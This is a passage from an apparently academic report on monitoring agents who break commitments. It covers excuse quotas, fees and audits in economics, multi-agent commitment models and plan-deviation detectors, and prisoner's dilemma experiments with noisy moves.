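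The public knows the bank has this temptation, so it doesn't believe the forecast and sets wages expecting higher inflation. Inflation ends up at 4% and output stays at its normal level. The bank would be better off if it had no private information.

In Canzoneri's adaptation of Green and Porter's solution, the public expects high inflation for one period whenever inflation passes a threshold. This keeps the bank honest, but the public still punishes it for bad forecasts.

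A simpler policy is to accept no excuses and fix money supply growth at 2%. This removes the extra inflation, but the bank can no longer respond to its forecasts even when they are right. In Oh and Garfinkel's model, with the figures above, the bank prefers the strict rule to complete freedom if the standard deviation of its forecasts is less than about 1.4 percentage points. If the forecasts vary by more than that, it loses more from ignoring them than it gains from lower inflation.

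Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, found that the best rule in their model lies between these extremes. Society caps inflation and lets the bank choose any rate below the cap. The cap should be tighter when the bank is more tempted to create surprise inflation. A monitor could similarly excuse small deviations without asking for a reason and forbid large ones, though this would sometimes block a large deviation that was justified.

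### Charging a fee

A monitor can also allow deviations of any size and make the agent pay for them. Suppose a deviation always costs the partner 5. An agent with a selfish reason gains 2 by deviating, and an agent with a real need gains 10. The monitor can't tell which is which, but it can require the agent to pay the partner a fee:

| Fee | Agent with a selfish reason | Agent with a real need |
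|---|---|---|
| None | Deviates and gains 2 | Deviates and gains 10 |
| 1 | Deviates and gains 1 | Deviates and gains 9 |
| 5 | Keeps to the plan | Deviates and gains 5 |
| 12 | Keeps to the plan | Keeps to the plan |

Any fee between 2 and 10 deters the agent that gains 2 from deviating but not the one that gains 10, without anyone examining their reasons. A fee of 5 also fully compensates the partner, who then no longer needs to care why the agent deviated. It works for other gains too, because the agent will deviate only if it gains more than the partner loses.

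The monitor has to know the partner's loss to set this fee, and the partner has a reason to exaggerate it. If the partner claims a loss of 12 and the monitor believes it, the agent with a real need keeps to a plan it should have dropped. The fee also assumes that the agent can pay. A neighbour with a broken leg has a good reason for missing the harvest but may have no money. Whether an agent will pay the fee depends on the size of its gain rather than the reason for it, so an agent with a selfish gain of 8 will pay 5 and deviate. This does no harm if the fee fully compensates the partner, but if the partner's true loss is 7, the agent has profited at the partner's expense.

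Governments use such fees in trade agreements. An *escape clause* lets a country suspend some of its concessions without violating the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two countries in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a country cooperates by opening its markets and defects by protecting domestic firms. The pressure on each government to protect its firms changes unpredictably. When the pressure is unusually strong, a government can impose a trade barrier, pay a penalty and return to cooperation in the next period with its reputation intact. The other country doesn't retaliate, because it may want to use the clause itself later.

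If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause all the time and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner show that the two countries would agree on a moderate penalty. They also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, since governments worry less about terms they can temporarily suspend. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) examines the harder case in which each government privately knows how much pressure it is under.

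A government can sometimes avoid the penalty for breaking a commitment by choosing a different excuse. Under the escape clause of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country had to negotiate compensation with the exporters it harmed or accept equivalent retaliation. It owed no compensation if it accused the exporters of unfair trade, such as dumping goods at very low prices. Rosendorff and Milner cite economists who call these complaints a poor man's escape clause. A monitor that penalizes honest excuses but not accusations should therefore expect more accusations.

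### Rationing excuses

Limiting excuses can deter selfish deviations even when agents can't pay money, because an agent that uses an excuse now has one fewer for later. Suppose real needs arise in 10% of rounds, independently of one another, and the monitor excuses ten unexplained deviations per hundred rounds. An agent that uses an excuse selfishly in the first round gains 2. If it saves the excuse, it has about a 54% chance of needing it later, when it would be worth 10, so the saved excuse is worth about 5.4 on average. Even a selfish agent therefore does better to save its excuses for real needs.

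*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) proved a general version of this result. In one of its examples, two people vote on many issues and each care strongly about half of them. If they settled each issue separately, both would always claim to care strongly. Jackson and Sonnenschein instead require each person to claim strong feelings on exactly half of the issues. A voter who exaggerates on a minor issue then has to understate a major one, so voters do best by being as honest as the quota allows.

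Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) show that as the number of issues grows, the share of false reports approaches zero and everyone's average payoff approaches what honest reporting would give. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, later had to loosen one of the theorem's bounds, but this conclusion still holds. Jackson and Sonnenschein trace the idea to a 1982 model by Townsend in which people insure one another against low income. Limiting how often someone can claim a bad year makes the insurance work almost as well as if everyone's income were visible.

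With a finite number of rounds, the quota never fits exactly. An honest agent has an average of ten real needs in a hundred rounds, but it has more than ten about 42% of the time. The shortage becomes relatively small only over long periods:

| Rounds | Excuses allowed | Average number of real needs without an excuse | Share of all real needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.8 | 4% |
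| 10,000 | 1,000 | 12 | 1% |

An honest agent that has run out of excuses must either keep to a plan it should drop or deviate and look like a defector. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's scheme, people report on all the issues together, but an agent that plays one round at a time and has good luck may reach round 98 with three excuses left and no reason not to use them selfishly.

A quota also works well only if the monitor accurately estimates how often real needs arise. If the true rate is 15%, honest agents lack an excuse for about a third of their needs. If it is 5%, they have about five excuses to spare, and each one they use selfishly lowers the partner's payoff by 5. The theorem also assumes that needs don't arrive together. When they do, shortages get worse. For instance, a hard winter could use up every farmer's quota in a month.

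Oh and Garfinkel mention a similar quota for central banks, which limits the size of deviations rather than their number. The bank may exceed its money target in one year as long as it meets the target on average over several years. This leaves the bank some flexibility and reduces the extra inflation without removing it.

### Auditing excuses

Sometimes a monitor can find out whether an excuse was true but can't afford to check every one. It can then check a random share q of them and impose a penalty F on agents whose excuse turns out to be false. A selfish deviation that gains 2 no longer pays if

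qF > 2.

If the monitor checks one excuse in ten, the penalty has to be more than 20. Severe penalties are only possible if the agent has enough to lose. If the agent can leave after losing 10, the monitor has to check more than one excuse in five.

Audits can also give wrong results. In the report's opening example, honest agents could support their explanations 90% of the time and defectors 30%. A selfish agent therefore incurs the penalty with probability 0.7q, so qF has to be about 2.9 to deter it. An honest agent incurs the penalty with probability 0.1q and loses an average of about 0.29 per justified deviation. Checking fewer excuses doesn't reduce this average loss, because the penalty has to rise in proportion. If the monitor checks one in ten, an honest agent that fails the audit loses about 29 for a deviation that gained it 10.

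Successful deterrence also weakens the monitor's incentive to audit. If no agent makes false excuses, every audit wastes money, and a monitor that notices this will want to stop. Agents that expect it to stop will start lying again. The monitor therefore needs a reason to keep checking, such as a fixed rule or a superior who counts the audits.

Some reasons leave no outside record to audit. A central bank's forecast, for example, exists only in the bank's own files unless someone else saw it before the bank acted. Oh and Garfinkel note that the US Congress or the administration could set up an agency to take part in monetary policy and reveal the forecasts, but they leave open the question of why nobody has done so. An agent that records its reasons with an outsider before deviating is much easier to audit than one that gives them afterwards, although it could still record a false reason.

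An agent may also have an honest motive for refusing to explain. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, but the company would pay her less once she had told it. She stays silent whichever task it is, so her silence doesn't reveal the answer. A supplier might similarly refuse to explain a late delivery because the reason is a trade secret. An auditor who could confirm that the reason is good without disclosing it would help. Farrell and Rabin make a similar point about mediators, who can reveal some of what each side tells them and withhold the rest.

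A quota can be combined with audits by auditing only the excuses beyond the first ten, but this works only if agents find audits burdensome enough to make the unexamined excuses worth saving. Honest agents would need an average of just 1.2 audits per hundred rounds and would no longer run short of excuses. But if audits were no burden, a selfish agent could use all ten unexamined excuses without a real need, then have its real needs confirmed by audit.

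### Partners who see different evidence

Talk has another use when no single monitor sees everything. For example, players of contrite tit for tat might avoid feuds over a misread move by telling each other what they saw, as long as they have a reason to be honest.

Kandori and Matsushima's *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (1998) and a separate paper by Olivier Compte from the same year show how talk can sustain cooperation in games with private observation. The players announce what they have observed, and the announcements determine how the group later treats each player. Players have no reason to lie if their reports affect only how the group treats others. This is easiest to arrange with at least three players, since two can then report on the third.

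Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, generalised their 2016 work on cartels. They found conditions under which partners can get nearly all the benefits of cooperation if they talk, but not if they stay silent. Each partner privately sees a signal, then both report their signals at the same moment and start a punishment if the reports differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each partner's signal is good half of the time. The signals match 95% of the time if both partners cooperated, but only half of the time if one cheated, because the signals are then unrelated.

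An honest partner's own signal is its best guess at what the other saw, so reporting it truthfully gives the best chance of a match. A cheater has no idea what the other saw, so whatever it reports will mismatch half the time. A mismatch is therefore ten times as likely after cheating as after cooperation, even though a bad signal on its own is no evidence either way. With the payoffs from the earlier partnership example (π = 2 and g = 1), punishing mismatches gives each partner about 1.89 per period, compared with 2 if there were no false alarms. The scheme fails if both partners report "good" every time, because their reports then match whether or not anyone cheated.

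*Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which long-term partners also need cheap talk to cooperate. But Sugaya (2011) proved that a *folk theorem* generally holds without talk if each player can observe enough different signals. This means that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that is better for all of them than what each could secure alone. Awaya and Krishna instead assume a fixed level of patience, which limits what players can achieve without talking. Partners who expect to work together for only a limited time therefore have more to gain from comparing what they saw.

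## Computer-science models of dropping a commitment

Partners who compare what they saw also need to know what they owe each other when a plan fails. Researchers who build multi-agent systems, which are groups of programs that work together, had to specify when an agent may drop a commitment and what it must then do, because a program has only the rules its designers give it. They also built programs that monitor other agents and detect when one leaves its plan.

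An example shows how the rules differ. A self-driving red van is bringing a parcel to a depot, where a blue van will collect it and deliver it to a customer by noon. On the way, the red van finds its road closed.

### Joint intentions

In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) argue that for two agents to act as a team takes more than each intending to do its part and knowing that the other does too. In their example, driver A leads driver B until B knows his way home. If A realises that he doesn't know the way either, nothing in this arrangement stops him from speeding off. Even if both drivers are considerate, B may see A make a turn, wrongly conclude that A has given up, and make other plans.

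What the drivers lack is a *joint persistent goal*. Suppose p is the goal and q is the reason for pursuing it. Two agents have a joint persistent goal if they mutually believe that p is not yet true and that both want it. "Mutually" means that each believes this, believes that the other believes it, and so on. They must also keep at least a *weak goal* until they mutually believe that p is achieved, that p is impossible or that q no longer holds. An agent has a weak goal if one of these is true:

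- It is still pursuing p.
- It believes that p is achieved and is trying to make this mutually believed.
- It believes that p is impossible and is trying to make this mutually believed.

If the red van has no other way to the depot, it stops pursuing the delivery at once, because a rational agent can't pursue what it believes to be impossible. But it then has to tell the blue van, and this new commitment lasts until both vans know that the delivery is impossible. The blue van isn't allowed to leave just because it suspects that the red van has given up. It can reasonably keep waiting because it can count on the red van to tell it if the wait is pointless.

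The definition treats losing the reason for a goal differently from achieving the goal or finding it impossible. If the customer cancels the order and only the red van hears about it, the delivery is neither achieved nor impossible, so the red van has to keep going until both vans know about the cancellation. If a longer road is open, the red van still has its goal and only changes its route. The definition doesn't require it to tell the blue van about the change, although that might be useful if the blue van sees it driving the wrong way.

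A monitor can check whether the red van sent a message, but not whether it believed that the delivery was impossible. If an agent stops work without sending a message, its silence is evidence against it. A message is weaker evidence in the agent's favour, since a van that preferred another job could send the same one. Levesque and colleagues accept that their theory gives no criteria for recognising true commitment or avoiding deception.

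They also assume that agents can always reach mutual belief, which is doubtful if the radio is broken. One solution they mention is to build a time limit into q. For instance, the vans could agree that their commitment ends at eleven if the parcel hasn't arrived.

### Conventions

In *Commitments and conventions* (1993), Jennings argued that coordination between agents rests on commitments and conventions. He defined a commitment as a pledge to take a specified course of action, and a convention as a means of monitoring commitments as circumstances change. To support his argument, he redescribed in these terms several coordination techniques that don't mention commitments.

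On this view, the duty to report an impossible goal is one convention among many, and designers can choose others. The two vans might adopt any of these:

- Reconsider the delivery only if every road is closed, and report this at once.
- Reconsider it if the parcel will be more than 20 minutes late, and report this before turning back.
- Never reconsider it before noon.

Under the 20-minute convention, the red van may turn back if the detour takes 25 minutes, and the blue van has time to find another supplier. Under the noon convention, the red van keeps trying even when every road is closed, but the blue van always knows what the red van is doing. Reconsidering plans often lets agents adapt but makes them harder to rely on.

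An agreed convention also makes the monitor's job easier. With the 20-minute convention, the monitor only has to check the length of the delay and the time of the report, rather than judge whether the change was justified. But a van that stops to help at an accident may break the convention and still be justified.

### Cancelling and releasing

A convention governs when an agent reconsiders, but it may leave open who has the power to end the commitment. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, identified the main operations that agents can perform on one. His later course, *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019), lists seven. Suppose that the red van promises to bring the parcel if the blue van books a loading bay:

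| Operation | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Sets up the commitment | The red van makes its promise |
| Detach | Makes the commitment unconditional | The blue van books the bay |
| Discharge | Satisfies the commitment | The red van delivers the parcel |
| Cancel | Withdraws the commitment | The red van says that it isn't coming |
| Release | Frees the agent that owes the action | The blue van tells the red van to turn back |
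| Delegate | Changes who owes the action | A green van takes over the parcel |
| Assign | Changes who is owed the action | A yellow van takes over the collection |

An agent cancels its own commitment but releases another agent from a commitment owed to it. Singh also allows the group in which the agents made the commitment to release an agent from it. He calls this group a sphere of commitment. If one company owns the vans, its dispatcher could release the red van without asking the blue one.

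*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh, 2013) uses a commitment life cycle in which the effect of cancelling depends on timing. If the red van cancels before the blue van has booked the bay, the commitment is *terminated*. If it cancels afterwards, the commitment is *violated*. A release terminates the commitment without a violation. The agents can also suspend a commitment and reactivate it later, which would suit a road closure that ends at eleven.

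The life cycle has no separate state for a justified violation. If the red van cancels after the blue van has booked the bay, it ends up in the same state whether it cancelled because of the closure or for a better-paid job. The red van could avoid this by delegating the delivery to a green van on the far side of the closure, but in Singh's work the red van remains ultimately responsible if the green van fails.

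A program can track these states automatically only if it has all the messages. If it misses the message in which the blue van releases the red van, it will record a violation that never happened. It also has to identify which commitment a release covers, since the blue van can't release the red van from a separate promise to the customer.

### Leaving for a price

In the 1990s, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed *leveled-commitment contracts*, which let either side leave by paying a penalty that the two sides set in advance. As with the fees discussed earlier, the agent needs no excuse. But since both sides can leave, each would prefer the other to leave first and pay.

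Suppose that the red van earns 10 for its delivery and the penalty for leaving is 3. If only the red van can leave, it does so when the detour costs more than 13, because it would then lose more than 3 by completing the delivery. Now suppose there is an even chance that the blue van has found better work and will pay 3 to leave. If the red van waits and the detour costs c, it expects

½ × 3 + ½ × (10 − c).

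This is better than losing 3 as long as c is below 19. With a detour that costs 15, the red van loses an average of 1 by waiting, so it waits. If the blue van stays, the red van has to spend 15 on a delivery that earns 10. Sandholm and Lesser showed that agents hold out in this way, but that both sides can still do better than under a binding contract.

Under a leveled-commitment contract, a monitor only needs to check that an agent that left has paid the penalty. But it should be careful about assuming that a silent agent will perform. Joint intentions oblige the red van to report that the road is closed, while a leveled-commitment contract gives it a reason not to.

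### Reasons that satisfy only some agents

When a contract requires a good reason for leaving, the parties may disagree about what counts as one. *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents* (Letia and Groza, 2013) presents a logic that allows for this disagreement. It builds on justification logic, which replaces "F is known" with "F is known for reason t", written t : F. It also ties each reason to an agent, so t :ᵢ F means that agent i accepts t as a justification of F. A weaker relation, t ◁ᵢ F, means that t explains F to agent i without justifying it.

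In one of Letia and Groza's examples, a seller delivers late and blames a supplier that hasn't sent the parts. This explains the delay but doesn't justify it, because the supplier may never have promised the parts or the seller may not have paid for them. An appeal to an emergency may justify the delay, but the buyer still doesn't know what went wrong. Letia and Groza therefore accept only commitments and other norms as justifications. An argument that includes a mere explanation at any step can explain its conclusion but not justify it.

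Agents can set different standards for accepting a claim. A lenient agent requires only an explanation, a rigorous one requires a justification, and a still more demanding one requires both. A cautious agent accepts a justified claim unless it also has a valid explanation for the opposite.

A lenient blue van would accept "the road is blocked" as a justification from the red van. A rigorous one might accept it only if the police had ordered drivers to keep out, because the red van is bound by that order. The customer might reject even a police closure as a justification if the contract required the red van to check for closures before setting off. The deviation would then be justified to the blue van but not to the customer, so a monitor acting for both would have to choose which standard to apply.

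Letia and Groza demonstrate the logic on an invented conversation about a trip to Valencia, in which a cautious customer worries about needing a visa. The travel agency points out that Swiss citizens don't need one, and the customer asks for an explanation of that rule before accepting it. The logic helps agents establish what kind of reason they have, but they still have to find out whether it is true.

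### Checking whether a team still agrees

An agent can only report a problem it has noticed. Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, collected dozens of failures by simulated helicopter pilots and soccer players in which none of the agents noticed that anything was wrong. In one case, three helicopters were supposed to fly to a waypoint, where two attackers would land while a scout flew ahead. One attacker's sensor failed, so it missed the waypoint and flew on with the scout. People watching the simulation usually spotted such failures quickly, even when they didn't know the plan.

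Kaminka and Tambe's program imitates these observers by comparing the agents with one another:

1. For each teammate, it finds every plan in a library that fits what the teammate is visibly doing.
2. It chooses the combination in which the team is following the fewest different plans.
3. It compares the agents' team plans, starting with the most general, and reports a failure if any of them differ.
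4. It infers what each agent must believe to be following its plan, and looks for a contradiction.

In the failed mission, the lost attacker could see that its teammate had landed, infer that the teammate had detected the waypoint, and land too. An earlier paper, *I'm OK, You're OK, We're OK*, justifies this approach by noting that it is often easier to see that two cars in a convoy are driving in different directions than to check each one's route.

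Any of the three helicopters can miss the waypoint, which gives eight possible cases. In six of them, the team ends up following different plans. Kaminka and Tambe tested several monitors on all eight:

| Monitor | Disagreements detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, assuming agreement where possible | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| One attacker, assuming disagreement where possible | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
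| The scout, assuming agreement where possible | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 |

The attacker has trouble because the scout flies forward whether or not it has detected the waypoint. Kaminka and Tambe proved that when behaviour is ambiguous in this way, a single monitor can't avoid both kinds of error with a fixed rule based only on how well the agents seem to agree. But the attacker could make both assumptions in turn and ask for confirmation only when the answers differ, which happens in four of the eight cases.

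The scout does better because it can see whether the attackers land. More generally, if all the team members monitor one another, they will together detect every disagreement without false alarms, provided two conditions hold. For any two plans, at least one member must behave visibly differently under each, and the plans a monitor considers must always include the one its teammate is really following.

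The program was less reliable at finding causes. In a second scenario, the scout was supposed to radio the attackers to come forward. The program detected all three possible disagreements without false alarms, but diagnosed only two of them correctly. In the third case, the attackers had stayed on the ground because the scout's message never reached them, which looked the same as obeying an order from headquarters to halt. The program chose between the two explanations at random and picked the order, so it misdiagnosed a communication failure as an authorised change of plan.

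Teammates can also agree and still fail. If all three helicopters miss the waypoint, they fly on together and the program detects no problem. Some disagreements are temporary. Kaminka and Tambe measured how long simulated soccer players took to agree again after one of them switched plans. In a game of 6,000 time steps, defenders in their 1997 team took an average of 57.5 steps without communication and 6.8 with it. A monitor should therefore give slow teammates some time to catch up, particularly if they can't communicate.

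### Inferring what an unseen teammate did

The helicopters could at least see one another. Banerjee, Loscalzo and Thompson (2016), in *Detection of Plan Deviation in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a detector for an agent that knows its teammate's plan but can't see what the teammate does. It uses expectation maximization, a standard method of estimation when some of the data are hidden. Here the hidden data are the teammate's actions and observations. Let δₜ be the probability that the teammate followed its plan at step t:

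1. The program starts with a guess for every δₜ, which was 0.9 in the drone tests.
2. It uses these values to calculate how probable each possible history of the teammate is, given what the monitor has observed.
3. It replaces each δₜ with the total probability of the histories in which the teammate followed its plan at step t.
4. It repeats the calculation until the values settle, and reports 1 − δₜ as the probability of a deviation at step t.

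Checking every history takes far too long, so Banerjee and colleagues found an equivalent calculation that tracks only the teammate's position in its plan. They confirmed that this was faster in a small game about a tiger behind one of two doors, then tried it on two drones that search a 16-cell grid for a target. The drones can't see each other, and whichever finds the target must send a signal and stop.

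In one scenario, the second drone found the target but failed to signal. The first drone later found the target in a cell that its partner should already have searched, and correctly inferred that its partner had failed to signal. In the other scenario, the second drone strayed from its route, found the target and signalled. The first drone headed for the cell where its partner should have been, found the target sooner than expected, and inferred that its partner had gone off course.

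Banerjee and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rates beyond these two handmade scenarios. They note that the program can't detect some deviations. For example, the second drone could wait in one cell and then skip two others without the first drone observing anything unusual. The program also doesn't infer what the teammate did instead, or which teammate deviated if there are several.

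The reported probabilities can also be misleading. In the second scenario, the drone could have left its route at either of two steps, and both explanations fitted equally well. The program first gave each a probability of about one half but then settled on one. To see why in a simplified case, let u be the probability that the deviation happened at the earlier step. The program sets the chance of a deviation to u at the earlier step and 1 − u at the later one. When it repeats the calculation, the two explanations get weights of u² and (1 − u)², so the odds between them are squared. A probability of 51% rises above 99% after seven repetitions without any new evidence, so a monitor shouldn't compare such a figure directly with a threshold for sanctions.

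### Counting wasted steps

With a full record of an agent's actions, a monitor can look for signs of trouble before a deadline passes. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments*, do this by checking whether each action brings the agent closer to its goal. Their program needs to know the goal and what every possible action does, but not which plans the agent might use:

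1. It finds the goal's *landmarks*, which are facts that must be true at some point in any successful plan. For instance, a parcel bound for a distant city may have to be on a plane at some point.
2. Before each action, it predicts which actions would make progress through the nearest landmarks.
3. After the action, it estimates the distance left to the goal. If the distance has grown and the action was not among those predicted, it counts the action as wasted.
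4. It declares the commitment abandoned if the share of wasted actions exceeds a threshold θ, or if it finds that the goal is out of reach.

Flagging only actions that fail both conditions in step 3 avoids many false alarms. In one set of delivery problems, only 19% of the actions that failed the landmark condition and 47% of those that failed the distance condition were wasted. All of the actions that failed both were wasted, and the program still detected 94% of the wasted actions.

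Pereira and colleagues then tested whether the program could recognise abandoned commitments in eight standard planning domains, including deliveries, ferry crossings and satellite observations. In the table, precision is the share of the program's accusations that were correct, and recall is the share of abandoned commitments that it caught:

| Threshold θ | Domains with no errors | Lowest precision | Lowest recall |
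|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 of 8 | 80% | 80% |
| 5% | 4 of 8 | 100% | 60% |
| 10% | 3 of 8 | 100% | 60% |

A higher threshold removed the false alarms but caused more misses. The exact thresholds are uncertain, because the article gives them as 0, 10 and 30% where it describes the test problems.

The samples were also small, with ten problems per domain at each threshold. The scores are consistent with the agent abandoning five of the ten commitments, in which case a precision of 80% reflects one false alarm among five honest agents. Precision would be much lower in a mostly honest population. If 5% of agents were defectors, as assumed earlier, and the program wrongly accused one honest agent in five, only 21% of its accusations would be correct even if it caught every defector.

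Pereira and colleagues describe θ as the creditor's patience, and two of their worked examples show how much the program's classification depends on it. In one, a truck has to take a box to a nearby location. It loads the box, reaches the right place after two unnecessary stops, and only has to unload. The creditor allows no wasted actions, so the program classifies the commitment as abandoned. In the other, a plane also wastes two actions, but it takes nine in all and its creditor allows 30% to be wasted, so the program classifies it as still committed.

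The truck would have failed under the plane's threshold too, because two of its four actions were wasted. The same small detour counts more against an agent with a short task than against one with a long task. On a long task, an agent that knows the threshold can waste quite a few actions for its own purposes without being caught.

### Telling a detour from quitting

All three programs detect that an agent has left its expected plan, but none of them can reliably tell why. Suppose the red van turns round at the barrier and takes a longer road to the depot. If the map in Pereira and colleagues' program shows the blocked road as open, the program will count the first part of the detour as wasted, just as it would if the van had quit and was driving home. Having the blue van watch for disagreement, as in Kaminka and Tambe's program, doesn't solve this, because turning back may fit both plans.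 If the blue van can't see the red van, it may be able to infer only that something went wrong on the way.

A monitor could test the red van's explanation by marking the road as closed and running the program again. The van's actions no longer count as wasted if it is taking the shortest remaining route to the depot, but they still do if it is driving home. The monitor should use the information the van had at the time, since an honest van may have been wrongly told that the road was closed. It also needs separate evidence that the van received this information, because a defector could invent a closure that fits its route.

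The program can also leave the decision to a person who knows more about the situation. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, built assistants that alert human supervisors of army units and robot teams when events threaten a plan. To avoid overwhelming the supervisor, the assistants estimate each alert's value before sending it. Experts judged fewer than 10% of the alerts to be unwanted. In a study the paper cites, 86% of alarms in a children's intensive care unit were false. The comparison is rough because an accurate alert may still be unwanted. The 10% figure also doesn't include problems that the assistants missed.

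## Experiments with people who cannot see each other's intentions

A supervisor who gets an alert still has to judge why an agent left its plan. Economists have measured how people make this judgement when a partner's bad move may have been an accident. Three linked studies used almost the same game but gave the players different information about each other's intentions.

### The game

Two anonymous players sit at computers and choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates loses 2 points and gives the partner a larger benefit, while defecting changes neither player's score. After each round, the game continues with probability 7/8, so it lasts eight rounds on average. When it ends, everyone gets a new partner.

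In the main versions, the computer reverses each chosen move with probability 1/8. Players know this, and they find out when the computer has reversed their own move. But they see only their partner's final move, so a defection may be deliberate or accidental.

| Study | Participants | Chance of a reversed move | Benefit to the partner | What players see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* | 384 at Harvard | 1/8, with some sessions at 1/16 or 0 | 3, 4, 5 or 8 | Final moves |
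| Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts* | 338 at Harvard, 210 of them from the 2012 study | 1/8 or 0 | 3 or 8 | Final moves and, in the new version, intended moves |
| Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* | 312 in Nottingham | 1/8 | 3 or 4 | Final moves and, in half of the sessions, what the partner claims to have intended |

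When intentions are hidden and the benefit is 3 points, errors make it impossible for players who care only about their own earnings to sustain cooperation. These players can sustain it if the benefit is 4 points or more.

### Overlooking the first defection

Players in the 2012 study behaved as follows in the last four games of each session, with errors in one move out of eight:

| Benefit to the partner | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
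|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to cooperate, all rounds | 32% | 49% | 61% | 59% |
| Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | 29% | 63% | 67% | 66% |
| Went back to cooperating after punishing | 15% | 18% | 33% | 32% |

(The paper also gives 17% for the first figure in the second row.) Errors made people more patient. When the benefit was 8 and the computer never reversed a move, only 42% kept cooperating after a first defection. Many players said afterwards that they had attributed their partner's first defection to chance.

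Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies people used by finding the mix that best fitted their choices, allowing for occasional slips. When the benefit was 8, the most common cooperative strategy was tit for two tats, which defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row. Only 7% of players used ordinary tit for tat, and nobody seems to have used Pavlov. Most of the patient players seem to have counted defections rather than forgiving single ones at random, as the generous player in game theory does.

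Counting makes sense because a single defection means different things after different histories. A partner who always chooses to defect is seen defecting seven times as often as one who always chooses to cooperate (7/8 against 1/8). Each visible defection therefore multiplies the odds that the partner is a constant defector by 7, and each visible cooperation divides them by 7. About 23% of players were constant defectors when the benefit was 8. If everyone else always meant to cooperate, the probabilities would be:

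| What the partner has visibly done | Probability of a constant defector |
|---|---|
| Defected in round 1 | 68% |
| Cooperated once, then defected | 23% |
| Cooperated twice, then defected | 4% |
| Defected in rounds 1 and 2 | 94% |

Tit for tat responds to the first three of these histories in the same way.

The threshold for sanctions from the start of this report gives a rough guide to when a player should punish. A player who chooses to cooperate with a constant defector loses 1.5 points on average, since the computer sometimes reverses the choice. Choosing to defect saves these 1.5 points, but it provokes retaliation if the partner is an honest tit-for-tat player. Allowing for errors and for the chance that the game ends first, the retaliation loses the player about 0.49b points, where b is the benefit. A false alarm therefore loses 0.49b − 1.5 points, and a miss loses 1.5. If b is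 8, the player should punish only when the probability of a constant defector is above about 62%. If b is 4, the threshold falls to 24%. If b is 3, it is zero, because punishing then loses nothing even when the partner is honest.

This calculation ignores longer feuds and the need to deter defection, but it fits what happened. Patience paid when the benefit was large and lost money when it was small. The expected earnings per game, given how the other participants played, were:

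| Strategy | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for two tats | 1.5 | 29.7 |
| Tit for tat | 2.4 | 29.0 |
| Defect forever after any defection | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Always defect | 3.7 | 21.0 |

With a benefit of 8, tit for two tats earned only about 2% more than tit for tat, so most of the gain came from being willing to cooperate again at all. That willingness mattered less with a benefit of 4, where the best strategy people used overlooked isolated defections but stopped cooperating for good after two consecutive rounds with defections.

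Patient players could also be exploited. With a benefit of 8, a player who defected in the first round and then switched to tit for two tats would have earned slightly more than anyone else, but almost nobody did this. A few participants reported cooperating at first and then defecting in the hope that their partners would blame the computer, but this strategy was too rare for its estimated frequency to be distinguishable from zero.

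The opposite mistake was more common. Sixteen percent of players defected in more than 85% of rounds when the benefit was 8, although this was a poor way to earn money. Someone who almost never cooperates can't find out how partners respond to cooperation, and noise makes this even harder to learn. A monitor that sanctions every deviation could stay too suspicious for the same reason.

Arechar and colleagues report that another team repeated the experiment with students at Caltech and got almost exactly the same results. Their own participants in Nottingham were less cooperative. With a benefit of 4 and no messages, they chose to cooperate in 33% of rounds, compared with 49% at Harvard. Arechar and colleagues suggest that the participants or the lengths of the games may explain the difference. Whether to overlook a first defection therefore depends on the other players as well as the payoffs.

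### Seeing what the partner intended

In the new version of the game run by Rand and colleagues, the computer still reversed one move in eight, but each player also saw which move the partner had chosen. This raised cooperation to about the level found without errors:

| Benefit to the partner | Intentions hidden | Intentions shown | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 8 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

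In theory, players who see intentions can do best by ignoring the final moves, which makes cooperation sustainable even with a benefit of 3. An estimated 77% of players used strategies that ignored final moves when the benefit was 3, and 69% did when it was 8. When a partner's intention and final move differed, players copied the intention in 82% of cases.

Players also used simpler strategies when the computer showed intentions. The share of cooperative strategies that depended on at most the previous round rose from 43% with hidden intentions to 74% with a benefit of 3 and 81% with a benefit of 8. Rand and colleagues conclude that people had been using longer histories partly to work out what their partners meant.

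Some players still cared about outcomes. With a benefit of 3, about 15% used a punitive strategy, in which they held accidental defections against the partner but gave no credit for accidental cooperation. With a benefit of 8, about 19% used a tolerant strategy, in which they punished only if the partner both meant to defect and succeeded.

These percentages correspond to only seven or eight people in each group. The evidence for punishing accidents is the stronger of the two, because the effect also appears clearly in the raw choices. After an intended defection with a benefit of 8, players cooperated 36% of the time if the computer had changed it to cooperation and 28% if it had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

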